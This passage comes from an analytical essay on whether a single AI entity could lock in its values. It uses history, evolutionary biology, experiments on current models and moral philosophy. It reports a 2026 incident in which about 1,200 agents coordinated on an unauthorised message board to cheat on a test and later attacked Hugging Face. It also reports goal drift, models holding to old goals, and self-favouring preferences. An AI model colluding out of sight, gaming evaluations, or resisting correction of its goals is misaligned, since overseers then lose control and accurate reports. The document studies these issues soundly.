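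The Catholic Church itself has lasted far longer than any of these governments. Its members still recite a creed from 381, and it has a central authority to interpret its teachings. Yet in 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared that everyone has a right to religious freedom, which is hard to reconcile with a crusade against heretics. Many Catholics regard this as a better understanding of principles the Church always held. So whether its values lasted depends on how broadly one describes them. The American Constitution raises the same problem, because it once protected slavery and now bans it.

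The Church preserved its central text almost perfectly but changed how it acted, which is evidence that copying a text isn't enough to preserve values. The case doesn't show that copying minds would also fail, because the Church's interpreters grew up in different centuries, whereas a digital institution could consult its original interpreters.

### Which causes of collapse would remain

Most of the forces that ended or changed past regimes would be weaker in a world run by one digital entity, although there is a gap in the argument for each:

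| Past cause of change | Would it still operate? | Where the inference is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign attack, as in Germany in 1945 | Not on Earth, since no rival state would exist | Distant colonies could rebel, and aliens could attack |
| The sight of richer societies abroad | Not in the same form | Regions within the singleton, or records of the past, could also provide a comparison |
| Death of the leader | No, because software doesn't age | Replacing an AI with a more capable version is also a succession |
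| Coups by insiders | Only if its AI subordinates had different goals | Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that they wouldn't |
| Popular revolt | Probably not, if AI did all essential work | People would keep some power for as long as the entity needed them |
| New technology and ideas | Yes, until technological maturity | Change would be fastest while the entity was still securing its position |

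A regime could still fail in other ways if these causes were removed. Suppose the yearly risk of a regime ending were 4% from foreign attack, 3% from coups and 1% from everything else. The regime would last 12.5 years on average. Without attacks and coups it would last 100 years, still far short of a billion. A regime could reach lock-in escape velocity only if it kept reducing the remaining risks too, including any that no human government has lasted long enough to encounter.

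The sample is also small and differs from the case of a digital entity. Caplan's argument rests mainly on three totalitarian regimes, all staffed by humans. There are good explanations for why those regimes changed, but no past government could copy its officials.

### How separate organisms became one

Biology offers much older examples of merger. In 1995 John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described "major transitions" in evolution. In many, organisms that could once reproduce alone came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole.

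One such transition produced mitochondria, the structures that supply most of the energy in animal and plant cells. They descend from bacteria that began living inside another cell at least 1.5 billion years ago. Biologists still debate whether the bacteria started out as partners, parasites or prey. Most of their genes disappeared or moved to the host cell's nucleus. Human mitochondria have only 37 genes and depend on the nucleus for more than 1,000 of their proteins, so they can't survive alone.

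This loss of independence helps to prevent conflict. In most species, mitochondria also pass to offspring from only one parent, usually the mother, so two unrelated lineages don't compete inside the same cell. But inheritance from one parent creates another conflict. More than a billion years after the merger, natural selection can still favor mitochondrial genes that reduce the spread of nuclear genes. In many plants, mitochondria pass through seeds but not pollen, so a mitochondrial mutation that stops a plant from making pollen can spread if the plant makes more seeds as a result. Plants have evolved nuclear genes that restore the pollen.

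A second transition turned single cells into bodies. An animal usually starts as one fertilised egg, so its cells have nearly identical genes and little to gain from competing. Most of them can pass on their genes only by helping the body reproduce. Cells with badly damaged DNA often kill themselves, and the immune system destroys some of those that don't.

Cancer occurs when these controls fail. A cell acquires mutations that let it keep dividing, and its descendants compete with the rest of the body for space and food. About one person in five develops cancer at some point. The cancer usually dies with its host, but one dog cancer has survived for thousands of years because its cells can pass from dog to dog.

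Stronger controls are possible. Elephants have many more cells than people but don't seem to get more cancer, perhaps partly because they have about 20 copies, rather than one, of a gene that helps stop damaged cells from dividing. Such defences evolved because many animals without them died and others took their place. A singleton would have no population of rivals to learn from in this way, so it would have to find the flaws in its own controls before one of them destroyed it. However, it could run tests and correct copying errors far more precisely than a body can.

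These cases show that independent agents can merge into a lasting whole, and they show some of the mechanisms that hold it together, but they don't show how often this happens. Mitochondria appear to have originated only once, while multicellular life has evolved at least 25 times. We see only the mergers that left descendants, and have no count of those that failed or of the occasions when one could have happened. No transition absorbed all its competitors, either. Single-celled organisms still vastly outnumber animals and plants, and the new wholes kept competing with one another.

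### Whether a merger would keep its parts distinct

Some people who work on AI and governance hope that humans and AI systems could merge as cells and mitochondria did. Biologists call it symbiogenesis when such a merger creates a new organism. The result might look like a singleton from outside but contain many distinct agents. Supporters think it could be more stable than a loose partnership, in which the stronger partner might eventually take over. They propose AI systems that each serve one community and help its members reach agreements. Larger groups of communities would handle only what the smaller ones can't.

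Sceptics think capable agents tend to become better at planning for the outcomes they prefer, and to gain influence because it helps them reach almost any outcome. They call this convergent consequentialism. An agent that sees further ahead can steer towards situations that give it still more control. Sceptics therefore expect selection among AI systems to push slower human partners out of decisions.

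The sceptics illustrate this with Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which AI "Minds" run enormous spaceships and treat their human passengers well. If the Minds competed for power, a rule requiring every ship to carry 100,000 conscious humans would encourage them to keep those humans alive with as few resources as possible. The rule would protect people's welfare only if the Minds as a group cared about its purpose and punished any Mind that evaded it.

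Supporters of symbiogenesis accept that somebody must be able to punish cheats, but they are more hopeful that this is achievable, because companies want AI they can steer and governments could ban the rest. In the Montreal Protocol, governments committed to phasing out Freon, a refrigerant that damages the ozone layer, before substitutes were economically viable at scale. The deadline then pushed companies to bring substitutes to market. Sceptics reply that Freon was far less valuable than advanced AI, and that hiding a dangerous system would be much easier than detecting one. This reply is strong, because banning Freon didn't require any country to give up a possible route to military dominance.

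Biology gives some support to both sides. Mitochondria have kept their own membranes and a little of their own DNA for more than a billion years, so a merger doesn't have to erase its parts. But hosts have kept mitochondria because they are useful. In 2016, researchers reported that *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla, had lost its mitochondria completely. Its ancestors had acquired bacterial genes that could do the one job it still needed mitochondria for. Unlike evolution, an AI could preserve a useless partner out of concern for its welfare, but only if the AI's goals included that concern.

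## Tests and observations of current AI systems

Researchers can test digital agents directly, whereas states and cells provide only indirect evidence about them. Today's agents, however, are far weaker than a singleton would be. Most of these tests use large language models, often set up as agents that can use software tools and work through a long task alone.

### Keeping a goal under pressure

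An AI agent usually gets its goal from a system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before it starts work. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents stick to such a goal by putting four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news stories and emails that favoured the other goal, such as complaints from investors about low returns, but never a direct order to pursue it.

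The researchers scored drift by comparing each agent with one that faced no pressure. If the unpressured agent put 80% of its budget into stocks that suited its goal and the pressured one put in 60%, the drift score would be 0.2 out of a maximum of 1.

Each run lasted 30 steps, each representing a quarter of a year. When the prompt only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits ended with average scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to cut emissions ended between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling agents to ignore everything except their goal removed most of the drift.

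More capable models didn't always drift less. When the goal was profit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o drifted more than the smaller models in their families. The most effective emails appealed to the models' training to be helpful, harmless and honest, for example by arguing that higher returns would help pension funds. Some of the drift may therefore have been a return to values the models already had.

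In a harder test, agents had to pursue profits temporarily and then switch back to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (pieces of text that are, on average, a little shorter than a word). Its only lapses were small failures to sell old stocks. The other agents were also worse at selling the wrong stocks than at no longer buying them.

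Arike and colleagues then tested what caused the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so length alone didn't explain it. When they replaced the agent's past replies with nonsense, agents became more likely to fail as the number of nonsense replies grew. This suggests that agents drift partly because they copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

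Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, none drifted under the same kind of pressure over 30 steps. The researchers then had the models take over a fund from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. In a longer version with a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original one. Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the unsuitable stocks they had inherited.

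The proposal to protect an institution's values by starting up fresh copies of a mind might fail, because a copy that read its predecessor's records could pick up the predecessor's drifted values from them.

Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the system prompt partway through a run. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, which an observer unaware of the change might have seen as a sign of stability. A model's tendency to continue a pattern can therefore make its goal look stable or unstable, depending on the pattern.

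These results come from only ten runs per experiment. Data from a second simulation, of a hospital emergency room, suggest that the effect of inherited drift depends heavily on the setting. There is also no agreed way to measure drift in general. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that testers can't yet reliably distinguish drift from acceptable adaptation. The same change in an agent's priorities may be acceptable if it responds to new intelligence, but not if the agent misread its orders.

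Both investment studies tested goals set by a prompt, which an operator can rewrite. A singleton's values would have to be more deeply embedded. In tests, some models have acted to preserve their existing goals, even without being told to.

### Whether models have coherent preferences

The argument that AIs could easily merge assumes that each has a utility function. Nobody writes one into a language model, but *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs that models acquire something similar during training. The researchers showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked each model which it would prefer. The list included getting a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property.

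The researchers then looked for a set of numbers that would explain each model's choices. They gave every outcome an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*<sup>2</sup>, to allow for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing outcome *x* over outcome *y* is then

Φ((*μ*<sub>x</sub> − *μ*<sub>y</sub>) / √(*σ*<sub>x</sub><sup>2</sup> + *σ*<sub>y</sub><sup>2</sup>)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* has an average utility of 2, *y* has an average of 1, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

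Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three options contained a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The value that larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average value of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

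The models' preferences also became more alike as the models grew. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is due to overlapping training data. If the trend continued, future AIs might have less to bargain over. But two AIs with the same preferences could still be rivals if each put itself first. In one analysis, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to judge futures in which their preferences had reversed. Larger models were more averse to large reversals, although the researchers say this doesn't show that current models actively resist change. Larger models were also generally more opposed to gaining power by coercion. In another experiment, the researchers altered a model's preferences to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new situations. So developers can still change a model's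 preferences, at least in part.

Other researchers doubt that a model has one stable set of preferences. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) reports that models' moral preferences look less consistent when researchers try several phrasings of the same question. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reviews earlier work in which questionnaire results changed with the prompt's language, the question order or the answer format. It notes that Mazeika and colleagues treat remaining inconsistencies as random variation.

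That treatment can hide a systematic bias. Mazeika and colleagues present each pair in both orders and combine the answers, so a model that always chose the first option would choose each outcome half the time. The method would record the model as indifferent between the two outcomes, even though its answers depended on the order of the options.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) examined whether these preferences affect what models do. It repeated the fitting procedure with seven newer models and four subjects, such as countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices set aside for testing, and never less than 88.9%, but the paper reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. A model can apparently rank outcomes consistently on a questionnaire without working to bring about the ones it ranks highest.

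*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines models on a related task, turning a person's description of their tastes into numerical judgments. It tests whether one stable utility function, measured in dollars, could reproduce a model's average judgments of items offered at various prices, and concludes that the judgments are inconsistent. This is weaker evidence about a model's own goals, since the model is estimating what someone else wants. But it suggests a risk for AIs that hope to write a successor's goals from a description of their own.

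### Averaging two neural networks

Engineers can already merge AI models. A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If two networks have the same design, engineers can average each pair of corresponding parameters. For example, a parameter of 0.58 in one network and 0.48 in the other becomes 0.53 in the merged network.

This fails when corresponding parameters have different functions. For example, a tiny network can remove the minus sign from negative numbers, so that both 3 and −3 give 3. It has two internal units, each of which multiplies the input by a parameter and passes on the result only if it is positive. The first unit's parameter is 1, so it handles positive inputs, and the second's is −1, so it handles negative ones. The network adds their outputs.

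A second network does the same calculation with its units in the opposite order. Both networks are always right. But averaging 1 with −1 gives 0 for both units, so the merged network gives 0 for every input.

Networks trained separately are very unlikely to end up with their units in the same order, since even a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders. Engineers can sometimes rearrange one network's units to match the other's, but the two may also have learned different methods. Networks trained from the same starting model mostly avoid these problems. If a company trains one copy of a model further on French and another on programming, the units stay in the same places and most parameters change only a little. Averaging the two copies often keeps much of both skills.

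French and programming can coexist in a merged model because using one doesn't prevent it from using the other, but goals compete for the same resources. If one copy had learned to invest in oil and the other in solar power, the merged model couldn't spend the same dollar on both, and averaging wouldn't give it a rule for dividing the money. It might split its budget, follow one copy's goal, or act differently depending on the wording of the request.

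Giving two copies equal weight in an average doesn't guarantee them equal influence either. Suppose a preference's strength is the product of two parameters. A copy with parameters of 3 and 3 would have a strength of 9, and a copy with 1 and 1 would have a strength of 1. Averaging their parameters would produce a merged model with 2 and 2, whose strength would be 4, although the midpoint between the copies' strengths is 5.

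AIs bargaining over a common successor would want an agreed division of resources and a way for both to check it. Averaging two models' weights provides neither. Researchers could measure the shortfall by fitting utility functions to both original models and the merged one. The models also have no part in the decision to merge, and the originals can keep running afterwards, so neither gives anything up.

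### Similar answers from different models

AI systems could become alike without anyone merging them. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* with 100 requests that had no single right answer, such as writing a metaphor about time. They studied more than 70 models and describe 25 in detail. Each of those 25 answered every request 50 times. The researchers used software to convert each answer into a list of numbers that reflected its meaning, then compared the lists to measure how similar the answers were. Identical answers score 1, and answers to unrelated requests mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

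When a single model answered the same request several times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote identical mottos for a social media page.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that answers to unrelated requests are a poor standard of comparison, because any two sensible answers to the same request will share a subject and probably some vocabulary. They therefore measured the similarity between answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and it was still typically 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of same-request pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. On this fairer comparison, the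 models still repeat themselves, but much less.

Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be. Jiang and colleagues describe most of the metaphors about time as variations on a river, with a smaller group about a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models, and 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, so the models might reflect human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but gave up because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

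Telling a model to act as a poet who avoids clichés also made its answers less similar, although the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. The similarity is therefore partly a default that users can change with different instructions, unlike a goal that an AI would protect.

### Whether chatbots narrow what people think

If people adopt ideas from AI models, and developers train new models on what those people write, the beliefs of people and models could reinforce each other. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) use "lock-in" to mean that one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade. They used a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations to study how this might happen.

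In the mathematical model, a chatbot and its users try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user combines private measurements with the chatbot's estimate and reports the result to the chatbot. The users treat the chatbot as an independent source, but its estimate is already based partly on theirs, so everyone counts the same evidence repeatedly.

Let *n* be the number of users, *λ*<sub>1</sub> the weight that the chatbot gives to each user's opinion, and *λ*<sub>2</sub> the weight that each user gives to the chatbot's. Each time an opinion passes from the users to the chatbot and back, its influence is multiplied by *nλ*<sub>1</sub>*λ*<sub>2</sub>. If this factor is above 1, the influence of old evidence grows faster than new evidence arrives, and the group becomes confident of a false answer. For example, 100 users eventually find the truth if both weights are 0.05, which makes the factor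 0.25, but never find it if both weights are 0.2, which makes the factor 4. Real users might avoid this by checking facts elsewhere, and Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each opinion less as the group gets larger.

In the simulation, GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people with varied opinions on a controversial topic, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another instance played an authority that read everyone's opinions and announced a summary. On all four topics, the simulated people ended up close together near one extreme. In one case they began in two opposing camps and had almost completely converged after 200 rounds. However, every participant was the same small model, was told how far to trust the authority, and received no new evidence, so real people might have resisted.

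The real conversations came from WildChat, a record of 837,989 chats between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT over a year. Qiu and colleagues sorted the concepts in these chats into a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They measured how much of the tree typically separated two concepts from users' messages. The score is 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, it would be 0.5 if any two concepts from the messages shared a branch of 1,000.

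The researchers focused on morality, politics and religion. Over the year, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward after each of three model updates, but other measures gave mixed results for one of them. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, though only two results were statistically significant.

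Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence because something else could have changed at the same time as the models. A year of chats also can't show that any narrowing will persist. If the effect is real, it could influence which values are common when an AI or a government first becomes able to make its values permanent, but it wouldn't by itself make those values permanent.

### Joint action by about 1,200 agents

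In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They focused mainly on 7 to 13 July.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says that about 1,200 agents working in separate computing environments used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had found a universal way to cheat on ExploitGym, the test they were taking. They then worked together for days to get the test's scoring system to accept the cheating. According to *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a Spanish-language summary of METR's report, the agents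 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, or about 58 per agent. About 700 of the agents later took part in the attack.

This is strong evidence that AI agents can organise joint work on a large scale without anyone telling them to. It also shows that they can do this without merging first. Someone who planned to control AI systems by running many of them separately could not assume that they would act separately.

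But the agents came from one company and were all working on the same test. They were more like Dai's company of AGI copies than like rivals who had to settle a conflict. They had an obvious reason to share a method that would help them all, and no agent had to give up its own goal to do so. About 500 agents didn't join the attack, though it isn't clear from the totals whether they refused, had other work or never saw the plan.

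### Who owns the computing capacity

A company or government would need a great deal of computing capacity to become dominant through AI. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. To compare different chips, Epoch converts them to equivalent numbers of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

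Google owns the most computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts its share at around 25% of all the capacity sold since 2022. About three-quarters of that share comes from chips Google designs itself. The other four companies would then have roughly 46% between them.

These figures are estimates, and Epoch AI attributes a significant minority of capacity to other owners it can't fully identify. Ownership also differs from use, since OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, rent most of the capacity they use. Epoch AI finds that the top developers together probably still use less than half of the total, although their share may grow a lot within a few years. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, launched in September 2026, estimates how much capacity five leading developers use.

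Concentrated ownership could make a singleton more likely because fewer parties would have to agree to a merger or lose a conflict. But the five companies compete with one another and depend on governments, power suppliers and chip factories that they don't control. The owner of a data centre can also cut off a developer that rents space in it. People run the five companies, so concentrated ownership measures human economic power. An AI could use that power only if people gave it control or it took control from them.

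### What tests of merger and permanence would require

None of this work has observed two AI agents with different goals merging. A test would need agents that had incompatible goals and controlled something of value. Researchers would then check whether the agents voluntarily gave all of it to a joint successor, and whether the successor kept to the agreed terms when one side could gain by breaking them. The closest existing cases each lack at least one of these conditions. Engineers choose which networks to average, shared training can make models' preferences similar without any negotiation, and the agents on the message board remained separate.

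The evidence for stability covers very short periods. The best agent in the first investment study didn't drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs, but its true failure rate could still be about 1% per run. The longest runs simulated 16 years of trading in 64 steps, but the model processed only about as much text as a novel contains.

The models' parameters also stayed fixed during these runs, so the experiments couldn't test whether years of learning would change an AI's goals. Developers often replace their models within a year or two and may deliberately change the values when they do. Nobody has yet tracked the goals of one continuously learning AI system for even 12 years, the length of Hitler's regime.

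## Moral philosophy: what would be lost if one entity shaped everything

Suppose a single AI came to power, used everything within reach and kept its goals for billions of years. If it killed or enslaved people on the way, most people would call that a terrible wrong. People agree much less about the value of what came afterwards. Some writers think a universe shaped by an AI's goals would almost certainly be worth close to nothing, while others think it could be as good as anything humans would have made, or better.

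### Why leaving out one value might ruin the rest

The best-known case for the pessimistic view is *Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality in detail, including our standards for improving that morality. Human values have many parts, and he argues that losing just one crucial part could make the future worthless.

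Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. An AI that shared every human value except our dislike of repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time, everywhere it could reach. Another AI might care about the feelings people enjoy but not about whether they correspond to anything real. It would repeatedly produce the feeling of helping a friend when no friend existed. In a related essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of his list of qualities we must not lose. He adds that we might want to befriend an alien species that had evolved just these three.

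A small calculation shows how one omission could do so much damage. Suppose a world's value is the square root of its pleasure times its novelty, and an AI has 100 units of resources to divide between them. An even split gives √(50 × 50) = 50. An AI that ignores novelty puts everything into pleasure and gets √(100 × 0) = 0. An AI that values both but weights them slightly wrong, splitting the resources 60–40, still gets about 49.

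The result also depends on how values combine. If the world's value were √pleasure + √novelty, the AI that ignored novelty would still achieve 10 out of a possible 14.1, or 71%. Yudkowsky's claim therefore holds only if some of our values are nearly worthless without the others. His examples make this plausible for a world without consciousness, but less so for one without boredom, since many people would see some value in a single wonderful experience repeated forever.

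One objection is that any successful mind would have something like boredom, because exploring is useful. Yudkowsky replies that an agent looking for the best option explores only while the search is likely to pay off, then sticks with what it has found. People, by contrast, want novelty for its own sake. Some critics accept his reply for a singleton but not for AIs with rivals, which they say would have to keep adapting. Competition could destroy other values, though, as Bostrom's 2004 scenarios suggest.

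Another objection is that the pessimists are provincial. Yudkowsky says he would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand. But wanting the future to be varied and surprising is itself a human value. A paperclip maximiser doesn't have this value, and such a future wouldn't appear without it.

### A future as the product of several factors

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, extends the worry to futures that people control. They set the value of extinction at 0 and of the best feasible future at 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between the two. They call anything above 0.5 "mostly great" and anything above 0.9 a "eutopia".

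MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people who live in peace and cause little suffering to animals. This society could still lose most of its potential value in ways its inhabitants might not notice. They might own conscious digital workers as property, or stay in one solar system when they could have filled billions of galaxies with flourishing lives. They might also be wrong about wellbeing. Lives full of striving and friendship could waste resources that would have produced far more bliss if only conscious experience matters, but filling the universe with blissful machines would be wasteful if knowledge and friendship matter in themselves.

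They suggest modelling the value of the future as a product of factors such as happiness, freedom and diversity. If a future reaches half the best level on each of five factors, its value is (1/2)<sup>5</sup> = 1/32, or about 3%, of the best possible, although the average score is 50%. One low score can make the product small even when the others are high. For example, six factors at 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.02.

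In another version, each of the five scores is a random number between 0 and 1. The average future is then worth about 3%. A future better than three-quarters of the others is worth 3.4%, and one better than 99.9% of them is worth about 48%. Fewer than 2% of futures are worth even half that much.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. A society wise enough to treat digital workers well would probably make better decisions about other things too. If all five scores were always equal, the average value would be 17%. If getting a factor half right reduced the total by only 10%, five such failures would still leave 59%. Forethought compares the future to a person whose life is going well except for severe depression or chronic pain. The comparison shows that one flaw can do great damage, but few people would say it removes almost all of a life's value.

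An AI with alien values might score zero on several factors, but under the model people aren't guaranteed to do well either. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill estimates that a future in which humanity avoids catastrophe would have, on average, 5–10% of the value of the best feasible one. By this estimate, if a worthless singleton took over, we would lose only that 5–10%, because people would probably have missed the rest anyway. That could still be an immense loss. According to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value need not be barren, and might be a world like ours with all the pain and harm removed.

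### Moral views that are hard to satisfy

How much we would lose under a singleton also depends on how value grows with resources. On a linear view, using twice as much matter equally well produces twice as much value. An ideal society that filled the Milky Way but left the other reachable galaxies unused would then achieve only about one 20-billionth of the possible value. If, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, the best uses of matter are far better than typical ones, a society would also have to use its matter in almost exactly the best way to achieve most of that value.

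A linear view of value ranks a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, above a guaranteed common-sense utopia in one solar system. Many people find this fanatical. The natural way to avoid it is to put an upper limit on value, so that extra galaxies eventually add very little.

Forethought argues that most such limits don't help. If the limit applies to the whole universe, including any aliens, humanity's contribution is a tiny part of the total. The curve is almost straight over so small a range, so the view is linear in practice.

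The limit could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. But suppose good and bad things count separately, each with a limit of 1, and a common-sense utopia in one solar system gets halfway to the limit for good things. A civilisation that filled 10<sup>22</sup> star systems would almost reach that limit. If one part in 10<sup>22</sup> of what it did was bad, it would also contain one star system's worth of bad things, enough to get halfway to the limit for bad things. Its total value would be about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, roughly the same as that of the single solar system.

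A view that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit is easier to satisfy. But it implies that adding one pleasant solar system could turn a future with a million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by happiness elsewhere, into a mostly great one. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this implausible and conclude that a mostly great future is probably a narrow target. However, each of these views has a consequence most people would reject, so the argument may show that our intuitions conflict rather than that a nearly ideal future is hard to reach.

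### A society with nobody to benefit

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a society of economic and technological marvels that contains no conscious beings. He calls it "a Disneyland without children". Competition could produce such a society, as in his mindless outsourcers scenario, but so could a singleton that didn't care whether anyone was conscious. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* has a similar example, an AI that makes genuine discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he admits he doesn't know whether such an AI is possible.

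A future with advanced science and industry but no conscious beings would be possible only if unconscious systems could do all the work that science and industry require. Philosophers who think consciousness depends on how a system processes information tend to expect some advanced AIs to be conscious, while those who think it depends on biology expect none to be. Researchers have no agreed test to settle the question.

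People who are more optimistic about AI-run futures argue that uncertainty about whether AIs would be conscious shouldn't reduce the value of those futures to almost nothing. If AIs were 70% likely to be conscious, and their experiences would be as good as ours, the expected value would fall by only 30%. The arithmetic is correct, but it's doubtful that their experiences would be as good as ours, because a conscious AI might be miserable.

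Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor argued in 2017 that a singleton might create huge numbers of worker minds that suffered, if pain was an efficient way to control their behaviour. Humans probably evolved empathy partly because they depended on one another, and a singleton might depend on nobody. If it did create such minds, the future could be worse than an empty universe. In draft work that Forethought cites, MacAskill estimates that bad things such as suffering should count about 4 to 10 times as much as good things such as happiness. At a weight of 5, a future with 10 units of happiness and 3 of suffering would have a value of 10 − 15 = −5.

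### Whether one mind could replace many lives

A conscious and happy singleton might still lack what exists only between people, such as friendship, love and disagreement. *Varieties of Doom*, an essay on the ways AI could go wrong, discusses a fictional AI named CelestAI that gives a person a new social circle. Everyone the person meets is CelestAI in disguise, and the essay suggests the person would probably forget this.

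If only experience matters, the person loses nothing as long as the illusion holds. But if love has value only when somebody else is there to return it, the person has lost one of the best things in life. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised the same issue in 1974 by asking whether people would plug into a machine that gave them any experience they wanted. Many people say they wouldn't, though some may refuse only because they dislike the risk or the change.

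A singleton might instead fill the universe with separate people, all copies of one ideal person. A billion identical happy lives are a billion times as good as one if we simply add up wellbeing, but no better than one if exact repetition adds nothing. Bostrom argued in 2006 that two brains in identical states produce twice as much experience as one, but even if he is right, the second copy might add less value than the first. MacAskill and Moorhouse list a future of nearly identical lives among the mistakes that could lose almost everything of value, since it would be a disaster if diversity matters greatly.

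A single vast mind might contain much of this variety. Its parts could have different memories and tastes, and could even love one another. Distance would encourage such differences, because the regions of a galaxy-wide entity would have to think separately. But at some point it would be more accurate to call the parts different people under one government.

Those within a singleton could still disagree in earnest, as citizens do in a democracy, even though the singleton had the power to overrule them. Bostrom's background enforcer would allow this, so a singleton need not destroy plurality. But a singleton that rewrote any part that disagreed with it would destroy plurality, however many bodies or processors it had.

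### Mistakes that nobody could correct

Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies that practised some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that these wrongs often weren't obvious at the time, even to the victims. A singleton that had permanently fixed the typical values of 1700 would have kept slavery.

Our own values probably contain errors just as serious. People with very different moral outlooks agree on this but name different errors, such as factory farming, abortion, extreme inequality or the decline of religion. A singleton that preserved today's values perfectly could therefore be a moral disaster without having any alien goals.

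A society that delayed to learn more would lose little compared with what it might gain. Suppose it has a 10% chance of choosing the right moral view now and would have a 30% chance after a million years of thought. If the value of the future depended entirely on that choice, waiting would triple the expected value. By Ord's figures, only about 0.02% of the galaxies now reachable would move out of reach during the wait. The comparison assumes that the society would survive that long and stay willing to change its mind.

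It is less clear that learning requires many independent people. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society needs dissenters and different ways of living because accepted opinions may be wrong. Much moral progress has come from groups who protested against their own treatment. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that protest doesn't work for those who can't speak up. Chickens can't protest, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. Future developers could also design digital workers never to complain.

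A singleton that wanted to find the truth might learn faster than a world whose members disagree. It could pursue billions of lines of argument from different starting points and consider objections that no human would have thought of. But copies of one mind might share its blind spots, and no outsider could force the singleton to consider their criticism.

MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state in which society can guide itself towards the best outcomes without first deciding what they are. Forethought suggests that in a viatopia extinction risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully. A singleton could in principle maintain such a state, but only if its goals allowed others to change its direction.

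### AI systems as heirs

In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano asks which AIs would be "good successors", meaning AIs we should be content to hand the world to even if they weren't trying to do what we want. Many people feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. They agree that a paperclip maximiser would be a terrible heir, but don't believe anyone would build one.

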